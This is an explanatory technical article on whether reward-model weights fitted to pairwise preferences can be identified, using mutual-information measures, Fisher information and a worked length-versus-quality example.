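# Identifiability of Reward Model Parameters: Information-Theoretic Measures and Ambiguity in the Learned Objective

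## What are a reward model, its posterior and an identifiable parameter?

A reward model gives a single score to a response to a prompt. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit the model to give the preferred responses higher scores. They then use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its answers. In statistics, a model's parameters are identifiable if data of a given kind can determine them. Identifiability matters for reward models because comparisons often don't show which property of the preferred responses made people choose them.

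In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers made 1,530 comparisons between answers of different levels, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of them. A reward model fitted to these choices could reward either the legal analysis or the word count, since the two favour different answers in only about eleven comparisons. To separate them, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answer to be longer than the better one, and lawyers from the original study judged 300 such pairs. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps the longer answer exactly as much as it hurts the shorter one, about 66% of the original advantage over chance is associated with length. Even this does not isolate a bias towards length, because a longer answer may contain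 more useful analysis and rewriting to a word target may change the quality.

The lawyers' comparisons are evaluation data, and the overlap in them is extreme. Public preference datasets lean the same way, but far less. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from earlier work by Singhal and colleagues, in which people picked the longer of two responses in 56–63% of cases. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward.

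### From comparisons to a score

Write x for a prompt, y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r(x, y) for the score. The Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, is the assumption that

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

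Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the log-likelihood loss, which is the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset. A comparison's term in this average is 0.69 when the model scores the two responses equally, 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 lower.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put a layer with a single output in its place. The network turns the prompt and response into a feature vector φ(x, y), for example the final hidden state at the last token, which has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B. The new layer, the reward head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

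r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y).

The probability of the observed choice is then σ(θ·Δφ), where Δφ is the feature vector of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If the features stay fixed, fitting the head is logistic regression on these feature differences. In practice, developers usually train the lower layers too, so the features change during training. The fixed-feature case is simple enough to work out by hand.

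Suppose a head has two features, quality and length, and the preferred answer in every training comparison is one unit higher on both. The model then predicts the preferred answer with probability σ(θ₁ + θ₂). A head with weights (2, 0) rewards only quality, one with weights (0, 2) rewards only length, and one with weights (1, 1) rewards both. All three give the preferred answer a probability of 88%, so these comparisons carry no information about which head is right. But if the better answer is one unit higher in quality and one unit shorter, the heads give it probabilities of 88%, 12% and 50% respectively. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes a reward model's extrapolation away from the labelled data as "learned rather than observed".

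The fitted score has two main uses. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximize expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model. At the optimum, given in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), so the size of the gaps between scores also matters. At β = 0.1, a lead of one point multiplies a response's odds against a rival by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so even a modest weight on the wrong feature can dominate what the trained model writes.

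### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Fitting returns a single set of weights, while Bayesian analysis keeps track of every set that remains plausible. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choices under given parameters, here the product of σ(θ·Δφ) over the comparisons. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over the parameters given the data. Wang and colleagues write down a prior over all the weights, the Bradley–Terry likelihood and the resulting posterior for a reward model with 9 billion parameters.

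Suppose that a single weight is either +1 or −1, with equal prior probability, and that the two responses in each comparison differ by one unit on the feature. If the response with more of the feature wins one comparison, the probability that the weight is +1 rises from 50% to 73%. After three such results in a row, it is 95%.

Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains. For a discrete quantity, it is H = −Σ p log p, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In the example, the entropy of the weight falls from 0.69 nats before any data to 0.19 nats after the three agreeing comparisons. For a continuous parameter, an integral replaces the sum, and halving the standard deviation of a normal distribution lowers its entropy by 0.69 nats.

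Mutual information, I(Θ; Y) = H(Θ) − H(Θ | Y), is the average fall in entropy over the datasets Y that might arrive. In the example, the mutual information between Θ and one comparison is 0.11 nats. *Estimating global identifiability using conditional mutual information in a Bayesian framework* (Bhola and Duraisamy, 2023) builds its measures of identifiability on this quantity, which one can compute before collecting any data. Mutual information is never negative, but a particular dataset can still increase uncertainty. If the second comparison contradicts the first, the probability of +1 goes back to 50%.

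An unpredictable label isn't necessarily informative about the reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models an evaluator whose log odds of choosing one response are η + βΔ*, where Δ* is the reward difference the evaluator would find after full deliberation, η is a default leaning, and β (not the penalty weight above) measures attention. With no default leaning and almost no attention, the label is nearly a fair coin toss, so its entropy is close to the maximum but its mutual information with Δ* is close to zero. Distinguishing a reward difference of +δ from one of −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels, so halving the attention quadruples the number of labels needed. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these evenly split labels assigns the two responses about the same reward, even if Δ* is not zero.

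### Identifiable parameters

Under the classical definition, which doesn't involve priors, a model is identifiable if different values of its parameter θ always imply different probability distributions over the data. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) start from this definition in *Think before you fit*, a tutorial for systems biologists, and distinguish two kinds of non-identifiability. Structural non-identifiability is ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data of the given kind, while practical non-identifiability results from limited, noisy or correlated data. They see no point in trying to estimate a structurally non-identifiable parameter and say one has to change the model or the experiment instead.

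The separate weights in the two-feature head can be structurally or practically non-identifiable. They are structurally non-identifiable if quality and length differ by equal amounts in every pair that the collection process could ever produce. If there are a few exceptions, the problem is practical, though solving it may require many more comparisons. At the rate found in *JudgmentBench*, it would take roughly 140,000 comparisons to get 1,000 in which the better answer is the shorter one.

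Parameters that nobody can estimate singly may still be estimable in combination. Bhola and Duraisamy give the example

y = θ₁θ₂d + noise,

where d is a known input. The values (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−2, −3) all give the product 6 and hence identical predictions for every d. More data will pin down the product and never the factors. The pair {θ₁, θ₂} is an identifiable subset, and replacing the product with a single parameter θ₃ removes the difficulty. A correlation coefficient can miss such a trade-off, because it registers only linear relations and the values that fit lie on a hyperbola.

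The ambiguity in this example does no harm to prediction, since every pair of factors with the right product defines the same function of d. Neural networks have many such ambiguities. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes them through the map from parameters to functions. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameters but leaves every output the same. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. Parameter identifiability means that the data determine the weights, which they do not for a deep reward model. Function identifiability means that the data determine the scores, up to shifts that no comparison can detect, and this is the property that matters for the objective. Both kinds of identifiability fail for the heads (2, 0) and (0, 2), which agree on the training pairs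 but score other responses differently. Preston and colleagues warn about this situation, in which a parameter that is unidentifiable and unimportant in the training context becomes critical when someone uses the model elsewhere.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker standard than recovering the scores. It counts a preference model as identifiable if infinite, exhaustive preferences suffice to recover a behaviourally equivalent reward function, meaning one with the same optimal policies. This standard is probably too loose for language models, because training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty depends on the size of the reward gaps, so two reward functions with the same best response can produce different models.

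Andrew Gelman argues that identifiability is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, in a discussion with Ben Goodrich titled *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*. His example is a posterior with a standard deviation of about 1 in most directions and 1,000 along one flat ridge. This posterior is a legitimate distribution, but along the ridge it is determined almost entirely by the prior. Gelman suggests measuring identification by how far the posterior for a quantity has moved from its prior, which makes it depend on the data in hand as well as on the model. Goodrich objects that most people who use the word rigorously mean a property that is fixed before any data are collected. In the comments, Radford Neal defends the classical definition and points out that Gelman could express his idea by saying "the posterior is the same as the prior". Gelman concedes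 the point about terminology but still holds that identification in his sense is a matter of degree.

Both views have merit because structural and practical identifiability are different. Neal's definition covers structural identifiability. For a finite set of preferences, Gelman's quantity is the useful one, and mutual information provides a scale for it. In the two-feature head, the posterior narrows along θ₁ + θ₂ but keeps its prior width along θ₁ − θ₂, so θ₁ − θ₂ is poorly identified.

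### Intended and encoded objectives

The intended objective is what the people giving the preferences want rewarded. Xing defines it as the evaluation a person would give after considering all the relevant information. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines it as a function only of attributes that determine quality, such as factuality and relevance, and treats length and formatting as spurious. But Yang and colleagues note that good legal work may need length to cover edge cases, so a lawyer's intended objective could include some of what looks like a bias. Raters also disagree, so a single intended function may not exist.

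The encoded objective is the function from responses to scores that a particular trained reward model computes. Many reward functions can explain the same preferences, as Lamparth and colleagues stress, but a trained model computes only one of them. Its weights are fixed, and anyone with access can enter a response and read off the score. The posterior can therefore be wide, because the preferences fit both rewarding quality and rewarding length, while the trained model still computes one definite function.

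To find out what a given model rewards, one has to test it on responses that have some of the properties but not others. The benchmark RM-Bench does this for style. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset, and it picked the correct response 87.6% of the time when that response was also longer or more heavily formatted. When the incorrect response had the richer style, accuracy fell to 42.4%, worse than guessing. Surface cues predict the chosen response in the training data, so checking the model's fit to those preferences would not have revealed the problem.

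## How does information theory measure whether a parameter can be learned?

With two weights, one can see that the comparisons determine θ₁ + θ₂ but not θ₁ − θ₂. This is impossible to see in a model with 4,096 weights, so an analyst needs to calculate a number for each parameter and each pair. Bhola and Duraisamy propose two such measures, both forms of mutual information. They work with engineering models in which the data are a function of the parameters plus noise, but the definitions require only a prior and a likelihood, which a reward model also has.

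Bhola and Duraisamy measure a parameter's identifiability by its conditional information, I(Θᵢ; Y | all others), which is how much the data reduce uncertainty about that parameter, on average, when all the others are known. Marginal information, I(Θᵢ; Y), is the average reduction when the others are unknown. They call a parameter locally identifiable if the data provide "sufficient" information about it at one particular setting of the other parameters, and globally identifiable if the data do so on average over the prior. They set no threshold for sufficiency because they think identifiability is a matter of degree and that the useful comparison is between parameters of the same model.

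An average over the prior can hide how much a parameter's learnability depends on its value. Preston and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is 1 + 1/θ. A small θ is easy to estimate from the output, but a large one is nearly impossible to estimate because 1/θ is close to zero whatever the exact value of θ. A prior that covers both ranges gives an intermediate score that describes neither.

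Pair dependence, I(Θᵢ; Θⱼ | Y, all others), measures how much two parameters compensate for each other. It is the information they carry about each other, given the data and all other parameters. For example, suppose a slightly noisy measurement of θ₁ + θ₂ gives 5. Someone who then learns that θ₁ is 2 can infer that θ₂ is close to 3. If the priors are independent, θ₁ carried no information about θ₂ before the measurement, so any such dependence comes from the data.

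### Estimating the measures by simulation

Few models have a formula for either quantity, so Bhola and Duraisamy estimate them by simulation. Bayes' rule lets them write conditional information as

I(Θᵢ; Y | all others) = average of log [ p(y | θ) / p(y | θ₋ᵢ) ],

where θ₋ᵢ stands for all the parameters except θᵢ. The numerator is the probability of the data under the parameters that generated them. The denominator is the probability of the same data when θᵢ is unknown and follows its prior. If θᵢ makes no difference to the data, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The procedure has four steps:

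1. Draw a full set of parameters from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset with those parameters and compute its probability under them.
3. Keep the other parameters as drawn and integrate θᵢ out. To do this, compute the probability of the dataset at several chosen values of θᵢ and take a weighted average, a method known as quadrature.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio, repeat the whole procedure for many draws and average the results. (The formula as printed leaves out the division by the number of draws.)

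The variance of the estimate depends on the number of draws in the outer loop. The draws are independent, so the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. In the cubic model below, the logarithm for a single draw has a standard deviation of about 1 nat, so 10,000 draws reduce the standard error of the average to about 0.01 nats. The bias depends on the number of quadrature points in the inner loop. If there are too few, the denominator is wrong in every draw, and averaging over more draws reduces the variance but not the bias.

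The inner error can be severe when the data determine θᵢ tightly, because only a narrow range of values then gives the data appreciable probability, and a coarse grid can miss that range. The computed denominator is then near zero, which makes the estimate far too large. With five points, the standard grid for a normal prior has gaps of about 1.4 prior standard deviations, while in the cubic model the plausible range for θ₁, given the other parameters, has a standard deviation of 0.05. Bhola and Duraisamy therefore use importance sampling, centring the grid on the value of θᵢ that generated the data and reweighting each point to correct for the move.

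Pair dependence needs the same outer loop and a different ratio:

log [ p(y | θ) · p(y | θ₋ᵢⱼ) / ( p(y | θ₋ᵢ) · p(y | θ₋ⱼ) ) ].

Computing p(y | θ₋ᵢⱼ) requires integrating over two parameters, so a grid with ten points along each axis has 100 points. A model with m parameters also has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is over eight million for a head with 4,096 weights. Networks with billions of weights need other methods.

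A score in nats is hard to picture, so Bhola and Duraisamy translate it into an equivalent variance. They imagine an instrument that measures θᵢ directly with normally distributed error, and ask how large the error would have to be for one reading to bring the same amount of information. For a normal prior with variance σ², the answer is

equivalent variance = σ² / (exp(2I) − 1).

With a prior variance of 1, a score of 0.69 nats corresponds to an instrument with an error variance of 1/3, and a score of 2.92 nats to one with an error variance of 0.003. A smaller equivalent variance therefore means a higher score. The equivalent variance depends on the same assumption as the score, so if I is the conditional information, the imaginary instrument is as informative about the parameter as the data would be to someone who knew all the other parameters.

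### Why a parameter with a high score can still be uncertain

That assumption has a consequence which is easy to miss. Consider how much somebody would learn about Θ₁ from the data and Θ₂ together. The chain rule of mutual information splits the total in two ways, depending on which arrives first:

I(Θ₁; Y, Θ₂) = I(Θ₁; Θ₂) + I(Θ₁; Y | Θ₂)

I(Θ₁; Y, Θ₂) = I(Θ₁; Y) + I(Θ₁; Θ₂ | Y)

If the priors are independent, I(Θ₁; Θ₂) is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives

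I(Θ₁; Y | Θ₂) = I(Θ₁; Y) + I(Θ₁; Θ₂ | Y),

or conditional information = marginal information + pair dependence. Compensation between two parameters therefore makes up part of the conditional score and can never lower it. A parameter that nobody can estimate may score high because the data would determine it if only somebody supplied its partner.

Conditional and marginal information can differ greatly when the measurement is of θ₁ + θ₂. If each parameter has a standard normal prior and the measurement has a noise variance of 0.01, the conditional information about θ₁ is 2.31 nats, but the marginal information is only 0.34 nats. Pair dependence accounts for the other 1.96. If the measurement is repeated 100 times, conditional information doubles to 4.61 nats, while marginal information stays below 0.35. The extra data only improve the estimate of the sum, and even knowing the sum perfectly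 would only reduce the standard deviation of θ₁ from 1 to 0.71.

Bhola and Duraisamy's own first experiment contains a milder case. The model is a cubic curve,

y = θ₁d + θ₂d² + θ₃d³ + noise,

observed at 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, with a noise variance of 0.1 and independent standard normal priors. They chose it because the exact answer is available for checking the estimator, and the simulated values agreed well with it. On this interval d and d³ rise and fall together, so an increase in θ₃ can make up for a decrease in θ₁. The curve d² has a different shape, which leaves θ₂ without a partner. The exact formulas give these values:

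| Parameter | Conditional information (nats) | Marginal information (nats) | Posterior standard deviation | Standard deviation if the other two are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 2.92 | 2.02 | 0.132 | 0.054 |
| θ₂ | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| θ₃ | 2.51 | 1.62 | 0.198 | 0.081 |

θ₁ is the most identifiable parameter by conditional information, but its posterior standard deviation is nearly twice that of θ₂. The first two columns differ by 0.89 nats for both θ₁ and θ₃, which is the dependence between those two parameters. The conditional scores count this amount twice, so they add up to 8.10 nats, although the data provide only 7.21 nats about the three parameters together.

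Bhola and Duraisamy noticed the reversal and report that θ₂ has the smallest posterior uncertainty at every noise level they tried. They correctly attribute the larger uncertainty of θ₁ to its dependence on θ₃. But they also attribute the low score of θ₃ mainly to its dependence on θ₁, and the identity rules that out because the score is calculated as if θ₁ were already known. The score is low because d³ is close to zero over most of the interval, so θ₃ has less effect on the data. Their conclusion that parameters with a higher information gain have higher posterior certainty holds for marginal information, but it holds for conditional information only when compensation is weak.

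Bhola and Duraisamy build on work that kept the two quantities separate. *An information-theoretic approach to assess practical identifiability of parametric dynamical systems* (Pant and Lombardi, 2015) measures identifiability by the expected fall in entropy and introduces the imaginary instrument. If single parameters are unidentifiable, it uses conditional mutual information to find sets that can be identified together. Its estimates combine random sampling with distances between neighbouring samples, which takes a lot of computation for large systems. *Information sensitivity functions to assess parameter information gain and identifiability* (Pant, 2017) avoids the sampling by treating the model as linear near the prior mean and all distributions as normal. Bhola and Duraisamy drop the normality assumption and return to simulation.

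Pant reports the marginal information, the conditional information and the difference between them, and his first example shows why all three are useful. It models blood pressure in an artery with two resistances, one for the large vessels and one, about ten times greater, for the small vessels. Average pressure depends on their sum, so 150 pressure readings over a heartbeat determine the sum precisely. At the lowest noise level, the readings give about 0.9 nats of information about the large-vessel resistance, and another 0.35 nats are "locked up in the correlation" with the small-vessel resistance. The shared amount is the same for both parameters, but it matters much less for the small-vessel resistance, because the readings already give nearly 3 nats about it. That resistance makes up most of the sum, so the sum alone almost determines it.

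Namjoo (2024), in *Bayesian forecasting with information theory*, objects directly to the 2023 measure. He proposes mutual information for judging planned physics experiments, and writes in a footnote that he finds no justification for conditioning on parameters that aren't of interest. Standard Bayesian practice is to average over them, which leads to marginal information.

The objection is sound when measuring how well the data determine a parameter, but conditional information is still useful for screening. With independent priors, it is an upper limit on marginal information, so a score near zero shows that the data contain almost no information about the parameter, even when every other parameter is known. It also takes less computation, because it needs an integral over one parameter, while marginal information needs an integral over all the others. A high score needs further checking,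 which includes measuring pair dependence.

Pair dependence gives only part of the answer because more than two parameters can compensate for one another. In a model with many parameters, the identity holds exactly if Θ₂ stands for all the others together. Checking the others one at a time can miss this compensation. Suppose one feature in a linear model is the sum of 100 independent features of equal size, divided by 10 to keep the same scale. With plentiful data, its weight has a pair dependence of only about 0.005 nats with each of the 100 other weights, which looks negligible. But because the feature is an exact combination of the others, no amount of data can separate its weight from theirs.

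### The methane experiment

The second experiment tests the measures on a model without exact formulas. Engineers simulate the burning of methane with a simplified scheme of two reactions, because the detailed one involves 325. At a starting temperature of 1,500 K, the simplified scheme predicts ignition nearly ten times too early. Bhola and Duraisamy gave it an adjustable reaction rate A, with

log A = 18 + θ₁ + tanh(θ₂ + θ₃φ) · T/1000,

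where T is the starting temperature in kelvins and φ is the ratio of fuel to air, equal to 1 when there is exactly enough oxygen. The planned data were ignition results at four temperatures between 1,100 and 2,000 K, all at φ = 1. The priors were again standard normal and the noise variance was 0.1. With 12,000 outer draws and five inner points, θ₁ had by far the highest conditional information, while θ₂ and θ₃ had similar, much lower scores. The estimated pair dependence was larger between θ₁ and each of the other two than between θ₂ and θ₃.

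Bhola and Duraisamy then fitted the parameters to data from the detailed scheme and plotted posterior samples of the parameters against each other. The plots showed no linear correlation between any two parameters, so an analyst who looked only at correlations would have missed the dependencies that the information measure found. They attribute this discrepancy to nonlinearity, which is plausible because tanh is strongly curved. Some of it could also come from averaging, since the plots show the posterior for one dataset, whereas pair dependence is an average over all the datasets that the prior could generate.

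The low figure for θ₂ and θ₃ also needs careful interpretation. At φ = 1 these parameters affect the reaction rate only through their sum, so they can't be distinguished however much data is collected at that ratio. As in the earlier example, even a perfect measurement of the sum would give only 0.35 nats about either of them. By the identity, any conditional information for θ₂ beyond 0.35 nats must be dependence on θ₃. A low estimate therefore means either that the data contain little information about the sum or that the inner grid was too coarse. The first is possible because tanh flattens out. Its slope is less than a fifth of the maximum once the sum is beyond ±1.5, which happens in about 29% of draws from the prior. Low pair dependence does not show in either case that the two parameters can be estimated separately.

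The fitted model still predicted ignition times well over a wide range of temperatures. Being unable to separate the parameters doesn't affect predictions as long as φ stays at 1. The settings (θ₂, θ₃) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) agree at φ = 1, but for a mixture with half as much fuel they give tanh values of 0.76 and 0.46. Similarly, the two reward heads agree on every training comparison but disagree elsewhere.

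### Fisher information, profile likelihood and Sobol indices

Most identifiability studies use older tools, most commonly the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the log-likelihood curves around a given set of parameters. Each diagonal entry is the curvature along one parameter with the others held fixed, and the inverse of the matrix approximates the covariance of the estimates when all the parameters are unknown. Pant shows that in a linear model with normal noise, adding the matrix to the prior precision gives the exact posterior precision. With standard normal priors, the conditional information for parameter i is then ½ ln(1 + Fᵢᵢ), where Fᵢᵢ is its diagonal entry. Treating conditional information as a measure of certainty about a parameter is therefore the same mistake as reading the parameter's uncertainty off the diagonal without first inverting the matrix.

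The matrix also shows the direction of the ambiguity, which scores for single parameters and pairs don't. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters about which the data give separate information, and its eigenvalues measure how much. In the cubic model, the combination 0.84θ₁ + 0.54θ₃ has an eigenvalue of 474, while 0.84θ₃ − 0.54θ₁ has one of 17, so the data determine the first about five times as precisely as the second. This analysis would also detect the feature made from 100 others, because an exact combination produces an eigenvalue of zero.

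Wang and Hao (2025), in *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models*, prove that, under their definition, all the parameters are practically identifiable if and only if the matrix is invertible. One of their test cases is the curve θ₁ + θ₂t² + θ₃[(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) + 2]. The bracketed term equals 2 at t = 1, 2 and 3, so observations at those times can't separate θ₁ from 2θ₃. Their method classified θ₂ as identifiable and the other two parameters as unidentifiable, although two of the three eigenvector combinations were identifiable. Changing the parameters along the third combination barely changed the predictions at the data points but spread them out between those points. In practice, the method needs a cut-off for eigenvalues that are small but not zero. Wang and Hao chose 0.0001, so their definition still involves a judgement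 of degree.

The Fisher matrix is limited because it replaces the likelihood with a quadratic approximation around one point. *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (2026) links two views of compensation between parameters by showing that strong correlations in the inverse matrix correspond to stretched contours of the log-likelihood. These correlations can make the normal approximation to the posterior unreliable. In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) call the matrix misleading for nonlinear models. Among their examples are an interval that the matrix made too wide, one it made too narrow, and one it made finite although the data left it unbounded on one side.

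The Fisher information can also be zero for a parameter that the data do constrain. If the output is θ² and the true θ is zero, a small change in θ has no first-order effect, so the Fisher information is zero. Yet an output within 0.01 of zero confines θ to between −0.1 and 0.1. Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, keep the second-order terms that the Fisher information matrix omits. They show that in such a case an error of size ε in the data moves the estimate by an amount on the order of √ε, so the data still constrain the parameter, but weakly. In a model of HIV infection, leaving those terms out made the estimate of one parameter's uncertainty wrong by more than a factor of ten.

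Profile likelihood avoids the quadratic approximation. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and records how well the model fits. A completely flat curve indicates structural non-identifiability. If the fit worsens on one side and levels off on the other, the data limit the parameter in only one direction. Refitting lets the other parameters compensate, so the result corresponds more to marginal than to conditional information. In the cubic model, the 95% interval for θ₁ is ±0.27 by profile likelihood, compared with ±0.11 when the other parameters are fixed at their best values. The refitted values also show which parameters compensated, and two-dimensional profiles apply the same method to pairs of parameters.

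Bhola and Duraisamy criticise profile likelihood for the computation it requires, since every point on the curve needs a new optimization, and for being local. The second criticism is debatable, since Preston and colleagues list profile likelihood among the global methods and Wang and Hao describe it as generally global. It searches the whole range of parameter values but uses a single dataset, so an analyst can't use it to predict what other possible datasets would show. Mutual information averages over possible datasets, which addresses this limitation but loses the detail of any one dataset.

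Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis. A parameter's first-order index is the expected share of the variance in the model's output that learning the parameter would remove, and second-order indices measure interactions between two parameters. Computing them requires no derivatives or optimization, but they don't account for measurement noise. When Bhola and Duraisamy increased the noise in the cubic model, the information about every parameter fell, but the Sobol indices stayed the same.

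Second-order Sobol indices also fail to detect compensation. In the cubic model, the effects of θ₁ and θ₃ add without interacting, so the estimated indices were negligible for this pair even though it had the strongest dependence. In the methane model, the index was highest for θ₂ and θ₃, the pair with the lowest estimated dependence. Sobol indices can show that a parameter is not identifiable, since data can't reveal a parameter that has no effect on them. But as Preston and colleagues point out, a clearly positive index suggests that a parameter may be identifiable and doesn't guarantee it.

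### The scores depend on the prior

All the information measures compare the posterior with the prior, so changing the prior changes the score even if the data stay the same. In the cubic model, θ₂ scores 2.67 nats under a prior with a standard deviation of 1. Widening the prior to 10 raises the score to 4.97 nats, although the posterior standard deviation remains 0.069. Narrowing it to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.56 nats and the posterior standard deviation to 0.057. The parameter with the lowest score is therefore sometimes the one known most precisely, because the analyst already knew it well. Bhola and Duraisamy acknowledge that the choice of prior can affect the result but do not address it. Wieland and colleagues warn that in Bayesian sampling, an informative prior can mask non-identifiability and needs to be based on real prior knowledge.

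Namjoo answers that every Bayesian inference depends on a prior, and suggests a rough scale for interpreting the scores. He thinks an experiment that halves a parameter's standard deviation, a gain of 0.69 nats, may be worthwhile, and mentions a fivefold reduction, about 1.6 nats, as a more conservative standard. Both thresholds are conventions and apply to marginal information. In the measurement of θ₁ + θ₂, the conditional score of 2.31 nats is above both thresholds, but the marginal score is below both.

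The scores can also depend on the choice of coordinates. Namjoo shows that mutual information doesn't change when a parameter is transformed by itself, for example from metres to feet or from a value to its logarithm, provided the prior is transformed the same way. The individual scores can change when a transformation mixes parameters. Replacing θ₁ and θ₃ in the cubic model with the two eigenvector combinations changes the conditional scores from 2.92 and 2.51 nats to 3.08 and 1.46. The data still provide 4.54 nats about the pair, but the new coordinates have no pair dependence, so each conditional score now equals the marginal one. The score of 1.46 nats belongs to the poorly determined combination, which was not apparent from the original scores.

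## What do these measures say about a reward model fitted to preferences?

No published study appears to have run the estimator of Bhola and Duraisamy on a reward model trained on preferences, and the closest studies address other problems. Wang and Hao applied their eigenvalue method to a small neural network fitted to a sine curve, and held fixed the neurons whose parameters the data could not determine. *Position*, an ICML paper, analyses the posterior of a Bradley–Terry model to study groups of users with opposing preferences. For an ordinary reward model, one has to derive the measures. This is easy for a linear reward head with fixed features, because a standard approximation turns each measure into a short formula.

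### From comparisons to a precision matrix

Give each weight an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

Σ log σ(θ·Δφ) − ½λ|θ|²,

where the sum runs over the comparisons. The curvature of this function, like the Fisher information, measures how tightly the data and the prior constrain the weights. Write p = σ(θ·Δφ) for the predicted probability of the observed choice. The second derivative of log σ(t) is −σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so the curvature with its sign reversed is

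Λ = λI + Σ p(1 − p) ΔφΔφᵀ.

Here, I is the identity matrix, and ΔφΔφᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the ith and jth feature differences. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the posterior's peak, with Λ as its precision matrix. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, uses Λ for its Bayesian linear head. Liu and colleagues give the term that a single comparison adds to Λ.

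A comparison adds precision only along the difference between its two responses' features. It adds the most when the outcome is hard to predict, because the added precision is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a given response wins. This factor is 0.25 at 50%, 0.105 at 88% and 0.018 at 98%. Since it is the same at 88% and 12%, which response wins affects precision only indirectly, by moving the peak.

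The information measures follow from two facts about normal distributions. The entropy is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant, and the variance of one weight when all the others are known is 1/Λᵢᵢ. Since the prior variance is 1/λ,

conditional information = ½ ln(Λᵢᵢ/λ).

When the other weights are unknown, the variance is the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse matrix, so

marginal information = −½ ln(λ(Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ).

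If all the other weights are known, the remaining two have a correlation of ρ = −Λᵢⱼ/√(ΛᵢᵢΛⱼⱼ), and

pair dependence = −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

Bhola and Duraisamy use the same entropy formula to obtain the exact values for their cubic model. The noise in that model is the same for all parameter values, so the precision is too. In a preference model, the precision depends on θ through p(1 − p). If two responses differ by one unit on each of two features, both are equally likely to be chosen under the weights (1, −1), but the choice is 98% predictable under (2, 2), where the comparison adds one-fourteenth as much precision. For a preference model, the formulas therefore give a local measure, valid near one setting of the weights, and a global measure has to average over the prior.

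### Length and quality

Take a head with two features, quality and length, and 400 comparisons whose outcomes are close to even. The two feature differences each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and λ = 1. With p(1 − p) close to ¼, the data add 100 to each diagonal entry and 98 to the other two:

Λ = [[101, 98], [98, 101]].

Each weight then has 2.31 nats of conditional information but only 0.89 nats of marginal information. The difference, 1.42 nats, is the pair dependence. Knowing the weight on length would reduce the standard deviation of the weight on quality from 0.41 to 0.10.

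The ambiguity is easier to see in the combinations s = (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 and d = (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps each prior variance at 1. The posterior precision of s is 199, so its variance is 0.005. The posterior precision of d is only 3, with 1 from the prior and 2 from the 400 comparisons, so its variance is 0.333.

This is practical rather than structural non-identifiability, because the correlation is not perfect. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains, for a similar model, that two weight vectors imply the same choice probabilities exactly when their difference is orthogonal to every feature difference in the data. With a correlation of 1, any two weight vectors that differ only in d would meet this condition, and the precision of d would stay at 1 however much data was added.

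The predicted reward difference between two responses has a posterior variance of ΔφᵀΛ⁻¹Δφ, which is largest for the pairs that expose the ambiguity. If one answer is a unit better than another, the standard deviation is 0.10 when it is also a unit longer, 0.41 when it is equally long, and 0.82 when it is a unit shorter. If the estimated reward difference is zero, two standard deviations either way correspond to a win probability between 45% and 55% for the better and longer answer, but between 16% and 84% for the better and shorter one. A held-out test set drawn in the same way as the training data would consist mostly of pairs in which the better answer is also longer, so the head would appear well determined.

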